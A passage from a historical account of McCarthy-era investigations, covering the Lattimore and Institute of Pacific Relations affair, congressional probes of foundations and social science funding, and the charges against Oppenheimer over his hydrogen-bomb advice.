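The institute's promise to be non-partisan became harder to keep as Japan's war on China worsened, because its staff could hardly analyze the war without seeming to take a side. Opponents could later treat any political position in the institute's publications as a breach of that promise.

In 1949 Mao's forces drove Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government to Taiwan. The United States had backed Chiang, and President Franklin Roosevelt had expected China to become a great power under him. Many Americans concluded that someone in Washington had "lost" China. According to *This Day In History*, shocked Americans looked for scapegoats, and persistent critics of Chiang were easy targets. Several of those critics had worked or written for the institute.

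Alfred Kohlberg, a textile importer and a member of the institute, began accusing its staff of Communist sympathies before Chiang's defeat. He had come back from China in 1943 convinced that the stories of Chiang's corruption were false. He made his accusations in an 80-page study, left the institute and started a rival magazine. He later advised Senator Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin.

### McCarthy's accusation

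McCarthy claimed in February 1950 that Communists were working in the State Department. Under pressure to name them, he accused Owen Lattimore in March of being the top Soviet agent in the country. Lattimore was a scholar of China and Mongolia at Johns Hopkins University who had edited Pacific Affairs from 1934. During the war Roosevelt sent him to advise Chiang, and he later ran Pacific operations for the government's information office. Lattimore was in Afghanistan for the United Nations when he heard the accusation. He called it "moonshine" and hurried home to testify.

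McCarthy had promised to "stand or fall" on the case, according to a 2000 article in Partisan Review, but he soon retreated. He said he had perhaps put too much stress on whether Lattimore was a paid spy, and that the real issue was Lattimore's power as the "architect" of American policy in the Far East. He also asked whether Lattimore's aims were American or Soviet. Evidence could have confirmed or refuted McCarthy's original claim that Lattimore was a Soviet agent, but the charges about policy and loyalty that replaced it were much harder to disprove.

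A Senate subcommittee under Millard Tydings, a Maryland Democrat, was already examining McCarthy's claims. In April it heard Louis Budenz, a former managing editor of the Daily Worker, the Communist Party's newspaper. Time's *Of Cells & Onionskins* reports that he called the institute infiltrated but not a Communist organization, and said Lattimore belonged to a Communist cell there. Budenz had no first-hand knowledge of Lattimore's membership and relied on what party superiors had told him. In 1947 he had told a State Department investigator that he recalled nothing to suggest Lattimore was a Communist. He first mentioned Lattimore to the FBI after the subcommittee began work.

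The committee's lawyer pointed out that Lattimore had raised money for Finland when the Soviet Union invaded it, and had supported the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Western Europe, despite Moscow's opposition. Budenz replied that the party allowed exemptions to people in delicate positions, Time reports. He said the Daily Worker's criticism of Lattimore's latest book was a trick to protect him. On this reasoning, both agreement and disagreement with Moscow counted as evidence against Lattimore.

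The committee's Democratic majority cleared Lattimore in July 1950, while the minority accepted Budenz's account. Two years later, Time called the result a "ringing clearance" but added that not everyone thought the matter was closed. Tydings lost his seat in November 1950. A diplomat who had also received a favorable report from the committee recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2014) that the Senate split over the report on strict party lines. He said the State Department became much more cautious after the election.

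### The hearings of 1951 and 1952

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, under Pat McCarran, a Nevada Democrat allied with McCarthy, then examined the same questions using the institute's own files. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 documents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Institute of Pacific Relations* (1952) covers the hearings, which ran from July 1951 to June 1952 with 66 witnesses.

The documents gave McCarran better material than McCarthy had. Time's *Absent-Minded Professor?* quotes the institute's record of a 1936 meeting in Moscow, at which a member of the Soviet council asked for a "more definite line" in the journal's articles. According to that record, Lattimore said he would like to meet the suggestion as far as possible, and that if the Soviet group started on such a line, he could get other councils to cooperate more fully. When senators questioned him, he said the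 line was the Soviet council's and there was "nothing Communist about it."

That answer was weak, since Stalin's government decided what a Soviet council could say. But Lattimore had also told his hosts that the journal had to serve every council, including Japan's, and could not take political sides. Soviet scholars had attacked him in print, partly for publishing a writer they considered a Trotskyist, and in the end they sent him only one article. Either a Soviet sympathizer or an editor trying to get articles from a difficult member could have said what he said in Moscow.

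Lattimore testified for twelve days, and interruptions stretched his opening statement over three of them. McCarran questioned him about details from the 1930s, which Lattimore had to recall from memory while McCarran had the letters in hand. The historian Karl Wittfogel, a former Communist, said Lattimore had known of his party background and had once given him a "knowing smile." Lattimore answered that if he had smiled, it was a "non-Communist smile." Wittfogel and a colleague also saw Marxist influence in Lattimore's use of the word "feudal." Nicholas Poppe, a Russian émigré who studied Mongolia, thought some of Lattimore's work superficial and uncritical but would not call him a Communist.

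In its unanimous report, the subcommittee described Lattimore as "a conscious articulate instrument of the Soviet conspiracy" from some time in the 1930s. It also concluded that Communists had used the institute to turn American policy in Asia toward their objectives. The senators accused Lattimore of not telling the whole truth on at least five matters, including his knowledge that a colleague, Frederick Vanderbilt Field, was a Communist.

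### The perjury case

A federal grand jury indicted Lattimore on seven counts of perjury in December 1952. In *United States v. Lattimore* (1953), Judge Luther Youngdahl of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the indictment did not accuse Lattimore of lying when he denied being a Communist or a party member. The first count concerned his denial that he had sympathized with Communism. Youngdahl dismissed four of the seven counts.

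The government appealed, and in *United States v. Lattimore* (1954) the D.C. Circuit held the first count void because "sympathizer" has no certain meaning. To sympathize can mean to approve of something or to feel compassion.

Prosecutors tried again that October with a two-count indictment. They now accused Lattimore of lying when he denied being a "follower of the Communist line," and cited several hundred instances from his statements and writings between 1935 and 1950. Youngdahl (1955), in *United States v. Lattimore*, examined their definition of a follower as someone who had "paralleled the positions taken" by the Soviet government, among others. The definition did not require orders from Moscow or contact with it.

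Youngdahl dismissed this indictment too. Perjury depends on what the witness understood his words to mean when he testified. Youngdahl noted that the prosecutors conceded they had written their definition after Lattimore's testimony, so Lattimore could not have had it in mind. The government's second appeal failed, and in 1955 the Justice Department dropped all charges, according to the catalogue entry for Gale's *FBI File on Owen Lattimore*.

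No jury heard the case, so the rulings don't establish that Lattimore's testimony was accurate. Several of the original counts concerned real discrepancies between his memory and the institute's files. Prosecutors had 15 years of his writings and the institute's records, but they never charged him with espionage or with lying about party membership.

### The Communists around the institute

The accusers were right that there were Communists at the institute. About ten of its associates turned out to have belonged to the party, and others sympathized with Moscow. Field, a wealthy heir, was chief assistant to the institute's leader, Edward Carter, for more than a decade. In 1937 he co-founded Amerasia, a magazine on Asian affairs with offices in the institute's building. The FBI found about 115 people who had written for both the institute and the magazine, and in 1945 it arrested several people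 connected with Amerasia over leaked government documents.

Later evidence linked two people who worked for the institute to Soviet intelligence. Chen Han-seng, a Chinese economist who worked with Lattimore on Pacific Affairs, belonged to the spy ring that Richard Sorge ran for the Soviet Union. Chen wrote in his 1988 memoirs that Lattimore had asked for a Chinese assistant through channels of the Comintern, Moscow's organization of foreign Communist parties. By Chen's account, his superiors sent him to New York, where he used the job as cover for espionage. Scholars have identified T. A. Bisson, who also worked for the institute, as the source "Arthur" in wartime Soviet intelligence cables that American codebreakers decrypted in the Venona project.

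The evidence against Lattimore is thinner. The decrypted cables don't list him among Soviet agents, though the codebreakers could read only part of the traffic. Alexander Barmine, a Soviet diplomat who had defected, told the subcommittee that his chief in military intelligence had called Lattimore one of "our men," according to the Cold War Radio Museum. The allegation is serious, and Barmine was in a position to hear it, but it is second-hand, and the chief could not confirm it because Stalin had him shot in 1938. William Sullivan, a former senior FBI official, wrote in a 1979 memoir that the bureau never found "anything substantial." If Chen's memoir is accurate, Lattimore recruited through Comintern contacts, which he should have disclosed, but the memoir doesn't show that he knew his assistant was a spy.

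His judgment of the Soviet Union was often poor, and readers had good reason to distrust what he wrote about it. In 1938 he published an article that praised Stalin's purge trials and said they sounded to him "like democracy." After a guided tour of a Siberian labor camp region in 1944, he wrote admiringly in National Geographic about the commandant's interest in art and music.

The party's own view of the institute complicates the subcommittee's conclusion. Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, testified that her spymaster told her to avoid it because it was "as red as a rose," which suggests that it was too conspicuous for spies to use. Budenz testified that party leaders thought it had more Communists than they needed to keep control. This suggests that the party believed it had influence in the institute, which is not the same as having influence over the State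 Department.

### From the loss of China to the motives of its experts

The accusers reasoned backward from the outcome. The Communists had won China, which pleased Moscow, so the accusers inferred that American policy had allowed it. China specialists had advised on that policy. Because their advice had resembled Soviet positions, the accusers concluded that the specialists had wanted the Communists to win.

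Each link in the charge needed its own evidence. To show that American policy decided the war, the accusers would have had to show that a different policy could have saved Chiang. An honest critic could reasonably have argued that point without mentioning anyone's loyalty. The accusers would also have had to show that the institute's scholars shaped policy. Robert Newman, a sympathetic biographer of Lattimore, claimed that Lattimore had no influence. That may go too far, since Roosevelt had sent Lattimore to advise Chiang, but Chiang's officials mostly ignored his advice, and McCarthy never showed that he had designed any policy.

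Prosecutors counted only the times Lattimore agreed with Moscow. A fair test would also have counted the times he disagreed and the times other liberals agreed. In 1940, when Stalin and Hitler were partners, he wrote that while Americans wanted Japan out of China, "we do not want to let Russia in." He also warned that Japan's brutality was spreading Communism faster than Communist teaching was.

A specialist who reported in 1944 that Chiang was losing public support gave Washington useful information, whatever he hoped would happen. After the Communists won in 1949, the same report could be used as evidence that he had wanted Chiang to lose. This standard put the experts who had been most accurate about China in the most danger.

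Some anti-Communist liberals made a subtler case. The critic Diana Trilling accepted that Lattimore was not a spy, an agent or a party member, but thought him "something far more dangerous," an independent thinker whose idealism happened to coincide with Soviet interests. Irving Kristol made a longer version of the argument, drawing on the subcommittee's report, according to Partisan Review (2000). Both were entitled to judge Lattimore's views harmful, but Trilling's argument did not depend on foreign direction or bad intent, so proving his honesty could not refute it. She acknowledged that the country could not legislate such people out of existence without doing the same to independent thought.

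### How the institute closed

William Holland, who led the institute in its last years, defended it before the subcommittee and had his statements printed as a pamphlet. The Online Books Page's *More about Institute of Pacific Relations* lists it as *Truth and Fancy about the Institute of Pacific Relations* (1953). In 1955 the Internal Revenue Service revoked the institute's tax exemption, claiming that the institute had spread partisan propaganda and tried to influence government policy. Holland sued, and in 1959 the court rejected all the government's allegations.

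The victory came too late to save the institute. The lawsuit had attracted some donors who cared about free speech, and they moved on to other causes once it ended. The large foundations had already shifted their money to Asian studies centers at universities such as Harvard, Columbia and Berkeley, and scholars increasingly took their work to the new Association for Asian Studies. These centers might have displaced the institute even without McCarran, but the accusations gave foundations a strong reason to prefer them. The institute dissolved in 1960. Pacific Affairs moved to the University of British Columbia, where Holland continued to edit it and headed a new department of Asian studies.

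### The specialists afterward

The government lost much of its expertise on China. John Carter Vincent, who had run the State Department's Far Eastern office, went to a post in Tangier and retired in 1953 after a loyalty board ruled against him. O. Edmund Clubb, the last American consul general in Beijing, left in 1952 after a suspension. The department dismissed John Service, who had reported from Mao's headquarters during the war, in December 1951. Robert McNamara, who ran the Defense Department during the escalation in Vietnam and had an interest in sharing the blame, later attributed Washington's ignorance of Asia to the loss of such men.

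University scholars fared better if they had secure jobs. Budenz named the Harvard historian John K. Fairbank as a Communist, and the Army refused to let him into Japan for research. Fairbank denied the accusation before the subcommittee in 1952. Harvard kept him, and within a few years he was running its new foundation-funded center for East Asian research. Johns Hopkins closed the school Lattimore directed but kept him on as a lecturer until he left for the University of Leeds in 1963. Bisson did not have a secure job, and Berkeley let him go.

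The field recovered because its money and people moved into institutions that could survive an accusation against one member. Universities could pay professors without relying on next year's grant, and their reputations did not depend on their China specialists. The institute had combined research, public education and meetings with Soviet delegates under one name, so the charge against a few of its staff threatened everyone else's work. The Association for Asian Studies also described itself as non-political. From 1958 the federal government paid for the teaching of Chinese and other languages under the National Defense Education Act, which made knowledge of Asia part of national security.

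Diplomats had no similar refuge. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the State Department had broken its own rules when it dismissed Service. The department took him back but kept him away from China policy, and he finished his career at the consulate in Liverpool.

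## Social scientists and their funders, 1950 to 1958

Between 1952 and 1954, two committees of the House of Representatives also investigated the foundations that had funded the Institute of Pacific Relations. Much of the questioning concerned social sciences such as sociology, anthropology, economics and psychology. These fields depended heavily on the foundations and had few defenders in Congress.

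### Why social science was suspect

The name "social science" was part of the trouble. In January 1953 the first of the two committees reported that many citizens confused "social" with "socialism." Pooley (2016), in *A "Not Particularly Felicitous" Phrase*, attributes the same confusion to congressmen who had opposed the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic and welfare programs of the 1930s.

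The subject matter of social science caused more trouble than its name. Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist, published a long study of American racism in 1944 with money from the Carnegie Corporation, and the Supreme Court cited it ten years later when it ruled against segregated schools. Representative Eugene Cox, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the first committee, supported segregation. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behavior offended many more people.

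Cox's committee also noticed that sociologists could easily seem to be preaching when they contradicted popular opinions. Few people think they are experts on nuclear fission, its members wrote, but most will readily give an opinion on divorce, juvenile delinquency or the psychological effect of segregation.

The FBI kept files on sociologists, including W. E. B. Du Bois and C. Wright Mills, and on many anthropologists. The anthropologist David Price, who obtained thousands of pages of these records under the Freedom of Information Act, concluded that campaigning for racial equality drew closer FBI attention than Marxist beliefs or party membership.

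Social scientists also had few sources of money. Federal support fell after the Second World War. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to fund basic research, but the law did not name the social sciences and referred only to "other sciences," according to the University of Toronto's *Social Science for What?*, a summary of a 2020 book by the historian Mark Solovey. Much of the field's support came from a few large donors such as the Ford Foundation, which had assets of about half a billion dollars, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which had about $300 million. Congress could cut off much of that support by frightening these donors, even if no professors were dismissed.

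### The Cox Committee

In April 1952 the House told Cox's committee to find out which tax-exempt organizations were using their money for "un-American and subversive activities." According to its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953), the committee's staff had less than six months to do the work. They sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organizations and heard about 40 witnesses. The complaints they collected ranged from Communist infiltration to tax avoidance and included a suspicion that foundations favored "internationalism."

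On the influence charge, the members accepted that Moscow had decided some twenty years earlier to infiltrate American cultural and educational groups, and found that the American Communist Party had set up a body specifically to deal with foundations. They concluded that the party had captured a few small foundations and obtained grants for many of its members and sympathizers, but that very few Communists had gained positions of influence.

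The most embarrassing example was Alger Hiss, a former State Department official and former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was convicted of perjury in 1950 for denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet courier. The committee could find no official action he took at the Endowment to further the Communist cause. The committee's other prominent case was Frederick Vanderbilt Field of the Institute of Pacific Relations.

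The committee also counted the fellows of the Guggenheim Foundation, which gives grants to individual scholars and artists. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of them unfavorably, and another 41 had ten or more "citations," which committee members thought made them "extremely bad risks." These 81 were about 4 percent of more than 2,000 fellows. The figure is a weak measure of Communist influence, because an unfavorable mention could mean little more than membership in a group on someone's list.

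People most often made the broader complaint that foundations supported work that weakened capitalism and favored socialism, even if it was not subversive. The members answered by distinguishing Communism from criticism of the existing order, and studying a subject from teaching a doctrine. They thought a university could study Russia without recommending its government, but they wanted "meticulous screening" of the scholars who studied it. They also recalled that a congressional inquiry in 1915 had heard the opposite fear, that foundations would become tools of wealth and reaction. They thought neither fear was justified.

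The foundations had cooperated fully. They admitted past mistakes and said they now took more care over whom they supported. They pointed to research on national income, markets and business cycles that had helped government and business. The larger ones already published detailed reports, and one trustee said foundations should operate "with glass pockets." The committee recommended that all foundations disclose their grants.

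The Rockefeller Foundation had meanwhile paid for a series of books, directed by the political scientist Robert Cushman, on the anti-Communist campaign. They included a study of the House Un-American Activities Committee and another of the federal loyalty program. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation and Civil Liberties during the Early Cold War*, Cushman knew that the project could itself attract accusations.

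### The Reece Committee

Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, signed the Cox report but added a note that the committee had lacked time and that the next Congress might usefully continue the inquiry. His party had just won control of the House, and he became chairman of a second committee. The Harvard Crimson's *Solid Foundations* reports that he won his first funds in July 1953 by promising to uncover the Communist roots of a "diabolical conspiracy" to spread socialism.

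In April 1954, Norman Dodd, Reece's research director, presented the findings of six months of staff work in *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations* (Dodd, 1954). According to The Harvard Crimson, he accused Cox's committee of accepting excuses for grants to Communists and of never asking why foundations did not support "projects of a pro-American type." He also attacked the Ford Foundation for its "dubious staff." One witness criticized Kinsey's research and the foundation grant that had paid for it.

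The accusation had changed since 1952. The Cox Committee had mostly asked whether Communists had got into the foundations or obtained their money, which investigators could check against names and grants. Reece's staff also asked whether the foundations had pushed American education and opinion to the left, which could be true without any foreign government being involved. *Foundations*, by the Reece Committee's lawyer, Wormser, quotes the complaint that people were using the fortunes of Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford to discredit the free enterprise that had created them.

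Some of the committee's observations were reasonable. SourceWatch's wiki page *Tax-exempt foundations* quotes an admiring account that credits it with exposing the big foundations' preference for "empiricism, centralized team research" and large universities over small colleges. The foundations did favor such work, and their choices shaped what ambitious scholars studied, but that is poor evidence of a plot to bring about socialism. The Cox Committee had heard a similar complaint, that grants moved the real decisions about research outside the universities, and had said it did not know enough to judge. Reece's committee could have held hearings on that question alone.

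H. Rowan Gaither, president of the Ford Foundation, told the Reece Committee that the foundation had spent no money on subversion, political purposes, propaganda or attempts to influence legislation. Wayne Hays, a Democratic member from Ohio, disrupted the hearings, and critics accused Reece of intellectual McCarthyism. According to the Capital Research Center, only three of the five members, all Republicans, signed the final report in December 1954, 18 days after the Senate condemned McCarthy.

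Reece had therefore failed to win over either of the committee's Democrats. His investigation still worried foundation officials, who knew that the government could revoke their tax exemptions, as it revoked the Institute of Pacific Relations' exemption in 1955.

### A survey of frightened professors

In 1954 Robert Hutchins wrote that "the entire teaching profession of the United States is now intimidated." Hutchins, a former head of the University of Chicago, ran the Fund for the Republic, an offshoot of the Ford Foundation that defended civil liberties. The fund spent about $165,000 on a test of his claim, directed by the Columbia University sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld.

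For a study by Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens, 155 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges and universities in the spring of 1955. Lazarsfeld chose social scientists because he assumed they had faced the greatest threat. He and Thielens published the results in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*. *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede, 2022) reconstructs the book's history.

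Lazarsfeld and Thielens built a scale of apprehension from seven questions about worries, such as whether a student might pass on a warped version of the teacher's political views, and precautions, such as toning down an article to avoid controversy. About half of the professors were neither worried nor cautious, about a third were worried but took no precautions, and about a sixth were both worried and cautious. The scale counted the last two groups as "apprehensive." Only 9 percent of those interviewed had toned down their writing, according to New Geography's *The Scared Professors*.

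The social scientists were much more tolerant of Communists than the public was. Thirty-five percent thought a college should not dismiss a professor who admitted to being a Communist, compared with 6 percent of the general population in an earlier survey. The more tolerant professors were also more apprehensive, and they were more common at better colleges, as judged by measures such as library size, budget and the share of faculty with doctorates.

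Apprehension rose with the quality of the college up to a point but fell again at the very best colleges, where by this reasoning it should have been highest. Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who advised the project, suggested that administrators at the strongest institutions did more to protect their faculty. Harvard had kept him on when he came under suspicion, and it kept John Fairbank too. But Lazarsfeld and Thielens had no measure of how well administrators behaved. They could only print a chart showing what such a measure would have to look like to explain their results, so Stouffer's idea is a plausible hypothesis.

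The survey's main weakness is that there was no earlier survey to compare it with. Two eminent reviewers disagreed about whether its figures supported Hutchins. The threshold for counting a teacher as worried was also low. Swanson explains in *A New Study Shows What Happened* that a teacher only had to agree with more than one of a list of statements, which included wondering whether a future employer might ask about his politics. Lazarsfeld and Thielens accepted that their categories were useful only for comparing groups of professors.

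Other features of the survey probably led them to understate the harm. They interviewed people who still had teaching jobs, so they missed anyone whom a college had fired or refused to hire. They held the interviews months after the Senate condemned McCarthy, and they thought it unwise to ask directly about left-wing views. Frightened professors also had little reason to confide in a stranger.

A fifth of social scientists said in 1955 that they had felt their academic freedom was threatened, and about a third said so when Neil Gross, a Harvard sociologist, asked half a century later, according to History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era*. The comparison doesn't show that the 1950s were safer, because professors may have come to expect more freedom.

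Lazarsfeld wrote in 1975 that he had studied the wrong thing. Hutchins had cared about protecting academic freedom, so Lazarsfeld thought it would have been better to ask how far administrators shielded their faculty from outside attacks. A professor can be calm because nobody threatens him, because his dean will defend him, or because he has stopped saying anything controversial.

### Alpert's umbrella

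Harry Alpert, a sociologist, took charge of the NSF's first efforts in social science in the early 1950s, with little support from the law or the agency's natural scientists. According to *Finding Sociology in Its Funding* (Zampieri and Bortolini 2022), which discusses Solovey's book, he proposed a program based on "an effective integration and partnership between the natural and social sciences." In practice he looked for projects that resembled natural science in their methods and aims, and left applied research on divisive problems to private foundations.

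This let him defend his program by telling physicists that their standards applied to it too, and by telling congressmen that expert reviewers had chosen the grants on scientific merit. His successor, Henry Riecken, called the approach "underdogging," meaning allying a weak cause with stronger ones, according to History of the Human Sciences' *Social Science for What?* (2021). In a 1960 passage quoted in New Books Network's *Social Science for What?*, Alpert explained that under broad scientific labels, the social sciences enjoyed "a protection and nourishment" that they lacked when they stood "naked and alone."

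The sums were small at first. In 1958 the social sciences received $600,000 of the NSF's $16.3 million research budget, less than 4 percent, and grants to social scientists were usually smaller and shorter than those to natural scientists.

Alpert didn't fully believe in the doctrine he promoted. He had written a book on Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, and was skeptical of colleagues who envied physics or thought only quantitative work mattered. He also valued applied research. He funded a narrower kind of social science than the one he admired because he judged that Congress and the scientists around him would not accept anything broader.

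### Behavioral science

In 1951 the Ford Foundation named its new social science unit the Behavioral Sciences Program. Donald Marquis, a psychologist who planned the work, wanted a label that congressmen would not confuse with socialism. He also wanted to break with older social science, which he and his allies considered speculative. The British and American governments did something similar in 2025 when they took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes.

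Scholars who wanted Ford's money soon began calling themselves behavioral scientists. Pooley finds that nobody ever defined the term coherently, but it usually went with quantitative methods and teams drawn from several disciplines. Ford made the term fashionable, but the political scientist Arthur Bentley had used it in a 1935 book, and the psychologist Clark Hull was using it at Yale by 1940.

The new name would not sound like "socialism" to a congressman, but Reece's supporters also disliked the methods it stood for, including team research and a reliance on data. The Ford trustees, whom Pooley calls skittish, closed the program in 1957. By then the label was well established, and it remained prominent through the 1960s without Ford's support.

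### Military money

The armed forces and the State Department also spent heavily on social research from the late 1940s. Many of the scholars they paid had worked for the government during the Second World War. Stouffer, for example, had directed the study of American soldiers later published as *The American Soldier*. Such scholars could answer the loyalty charge by pointing out that the government had already trusted them with military work.

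RAND, which did research mainly for the Air Force, employed social scientists alongside mathematicians and engineers. Its trustees overlapped with those of the large foundations. According to SourceWatch, the Reece Committee listed three trustees whom RAND shared with Ford, two with Carnegie and two with Rockefeller. Gaither chaired RAND's board. The committee was right to see these connections as a sign of concentrated power, but they fit badly with the idea that the foundations were undermining the country, because the same men were overseeing research on how to fight the Soviet Union.

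This patronage also made social scientists easier to punish. Stouffer had more military credentials than almost anyone in his field, but while he was preparing a study of public attitudes to Communism for the Fund for the Republic, officials threatened to revoke the security clearance he needed as a consultant to the Defense Department. His daughter remembered him as "intensely patriotic" and said it was impossible to describe his anguish.

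### What the field gave up

Solovey argues that the NSF's early choices tied American social science to a "scientistic" model, in which the natural sciences set the standard. Scholars who wanted NSF support had to avoid left-wing politics and open engagement with social problems. The model also left out interpretive work, in which a researcher tries to understand what an event or custom means to the people involved.

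Alpert's division of labor made this worse for research on race and poverty. He had left controversial subjects to the private foundations, which Congress had just investigated, and Ford closed its behavioral program soon afterward. A sociologist with a provocative proposal could therefore find both the public agency and the foundations too cautious to fund it.

The exclusions were less complete than this suggests. Solovey presents the anthropologist Clifford Geertz as the leading figure of the interpretive approach that the NSF wouldn't fund. But Geertz did his early fieldwork in Java on a Ford-sponsored team and spent a year at the Ford-supported research center in Palo Alto. From 1970 he led social science at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Zampieri and Bortolini use his career to show that a talented scholar with the right teachers could prosper outside the NSF's model.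 Scholars without those connections had fewer alternatives.

Political fear wasn't the only reason for the change. In the 1930s, well before McCarthy, Hull's group at Yale was using Rockefeller money to try to build a unified science of behavior modeled on physics. Many social scientists also came home from the war believing that teams using quantitative methods would soon discover general laws. In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe describes historians objecting to the phrase "Cold War social science" because decolonization, rights movements and older intellectual traditions also shaped the field. The investigations probably strengthened a preference that many researchers already had.

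Whether the strategy worked depends on the period. Social science survived the 1950s at the NSF and then grew with the agency. Its budget rose from $2.2 million in 1960 to $15.3 million in 1969, and its share reached a record of about 7 percent in the late 1960s, according to the University of Toronto's *Hampered by 'scientism?'*. Sympathetic presidents and a huge increase in spending on all science explain much of that growth, but social scientists could benefit from it only because they were already inside the agency.

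In the 1970s conservatives attacked an NSF school curriculum that taught children about human evolution and culture, and Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat, mocked research grants he considered wasteful. The NSF closed its social science division in 1975 and moved the social sciences under biology. In 1982 the Reagan administration cut the social science budget from $33 million to $10.1 million. Solovey finds that officials presented the cut as a way to save money but were also worried about the field's ideology.

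Social scientists responded by setting up a permanent lobbying organization, the Consortium of Social Science Associations, which won support in both parties. Associating themselves with natural scientists had not been enough, partly because some powerful scientists and engineers were criticizing them too. They still stressed their kinship with natural science, but they now had people arguing in Congress specifically for social science.

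The dispute has continued. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed eliminating the NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (Pirtle 2026). Solovey wants a new federal agency for the social sciences. It could judge interpretive and applied work by standards that suit it, but an unfriendly Congress could abolish the agency without affecting physics or biology.

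## The Oppenheimer security hearing, 1954

Social scientists had sought protection by associating themselves with physicists, who had become heroes for their wartime work on the atomic bomb. In 1954 the government stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the country's most famous physicists, of his security clearance. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Until 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The commission's charges against him included the advice he had given it.

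### The advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the United States to answer with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super." An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb fuses light ones and needs an atomic bomb to ignite it. The commission asked its nine advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build one. Eight of them met in Washington on October 29 and 30, and the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden.

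The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and none of the eight members present dissented. They wrote that the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, which might take many tests. The weapon would probably need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the Atomic Energy Commission would have to make in reactors it was using to produce plutonium. The members still gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of success within five years. They couldn't tell whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy more per dollar than atomic bombs.

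Their moral objection followed from the physics. The main fuel is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the weapon's power has no natural limit. The members expected a hydrogen bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles, so using one would kill huge numbers of civilians. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

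Six of the advisers anticipated the argument that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They replied that an American program would not deter the Soviets, and that the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought American instruments would very probably detect a foreign test. The committee also urged more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and asked the commission to study how to expand production of bomb material, which people who wanted to weaken the country would hardly have recommended. The six were less accurate about Soviet abilities, writing that it was "by no means certain" Moscow would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

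On January 31, 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman a few months later because he doubted he should lead a committee working on a program he had opposed. He stayed for two more years.

### The panel of 1952

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed Oppenheimer and four others to a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. The others included Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA.

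The panel urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, planned for November 1, and favored an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test. Members argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and push them to work harder. Soviet scientists might also learn about the design from the debris. The panel believed that each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, and that America's lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make a delay safe. Bush added that Truman should not leave his successor a more dangerous world by testing days before an election.

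According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, made the main argument against the panel's proposal at its May 6 meeting. He said the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it by testing. He criticized the policy without making any claim about the panel's motives.

In the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), officials wrote that they did not want to appear to suppress any report by the panel. But in October, Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett quickly dismissed the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. The test took place on schedule. The panel's final report, in January 1953, called for more openness about nuclear dangers, and President Eisenhower liked that advice enough to plan a publicity campaign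 around it.

### How advice became a charge

By then Oppenheimer had powerful enemies. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes how he humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing in 1949 by dismissing Strauss's worries about exporting radioactive isotopes. Oppenheimer later angered the Air Force by supporting smaller battlefield weapons and better air defenses. When Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the commission in June 1953, Strauss told the president he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

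That November William Borden, a former director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the influence charge outright in a letter to the FBI, writing that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent. The FBI found that Borden had distorted some of the evidence but still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. A security official at the commission dismissed the letter as a rehash of old material. Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's clearance on December 3, while his staff worried about what Senator McCarthy might do with the story.

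Strauss hoped that Oppenheimer would resign quietly, but Oppenheimer replied that this would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve the government. On December 23 Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, sent him the charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his donations to Communist causes before and early in the war. The last concerned the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed it on moral grounds and had claimed that it was not feasible, that the country lacked the facilities and scientists to develop it, and that it was politically undesirable. Nichols also alleged that he had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, sent the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. This opposition, Nichols wrote, had "definitely slowed down its development."

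Part of that paragraph accused Oppenheimer, an adviser, of giving advice the commission had requested. The government could fairly ask whether he had lobbied the laboratory against an official decision, but Nichols did not separate the two accusations.

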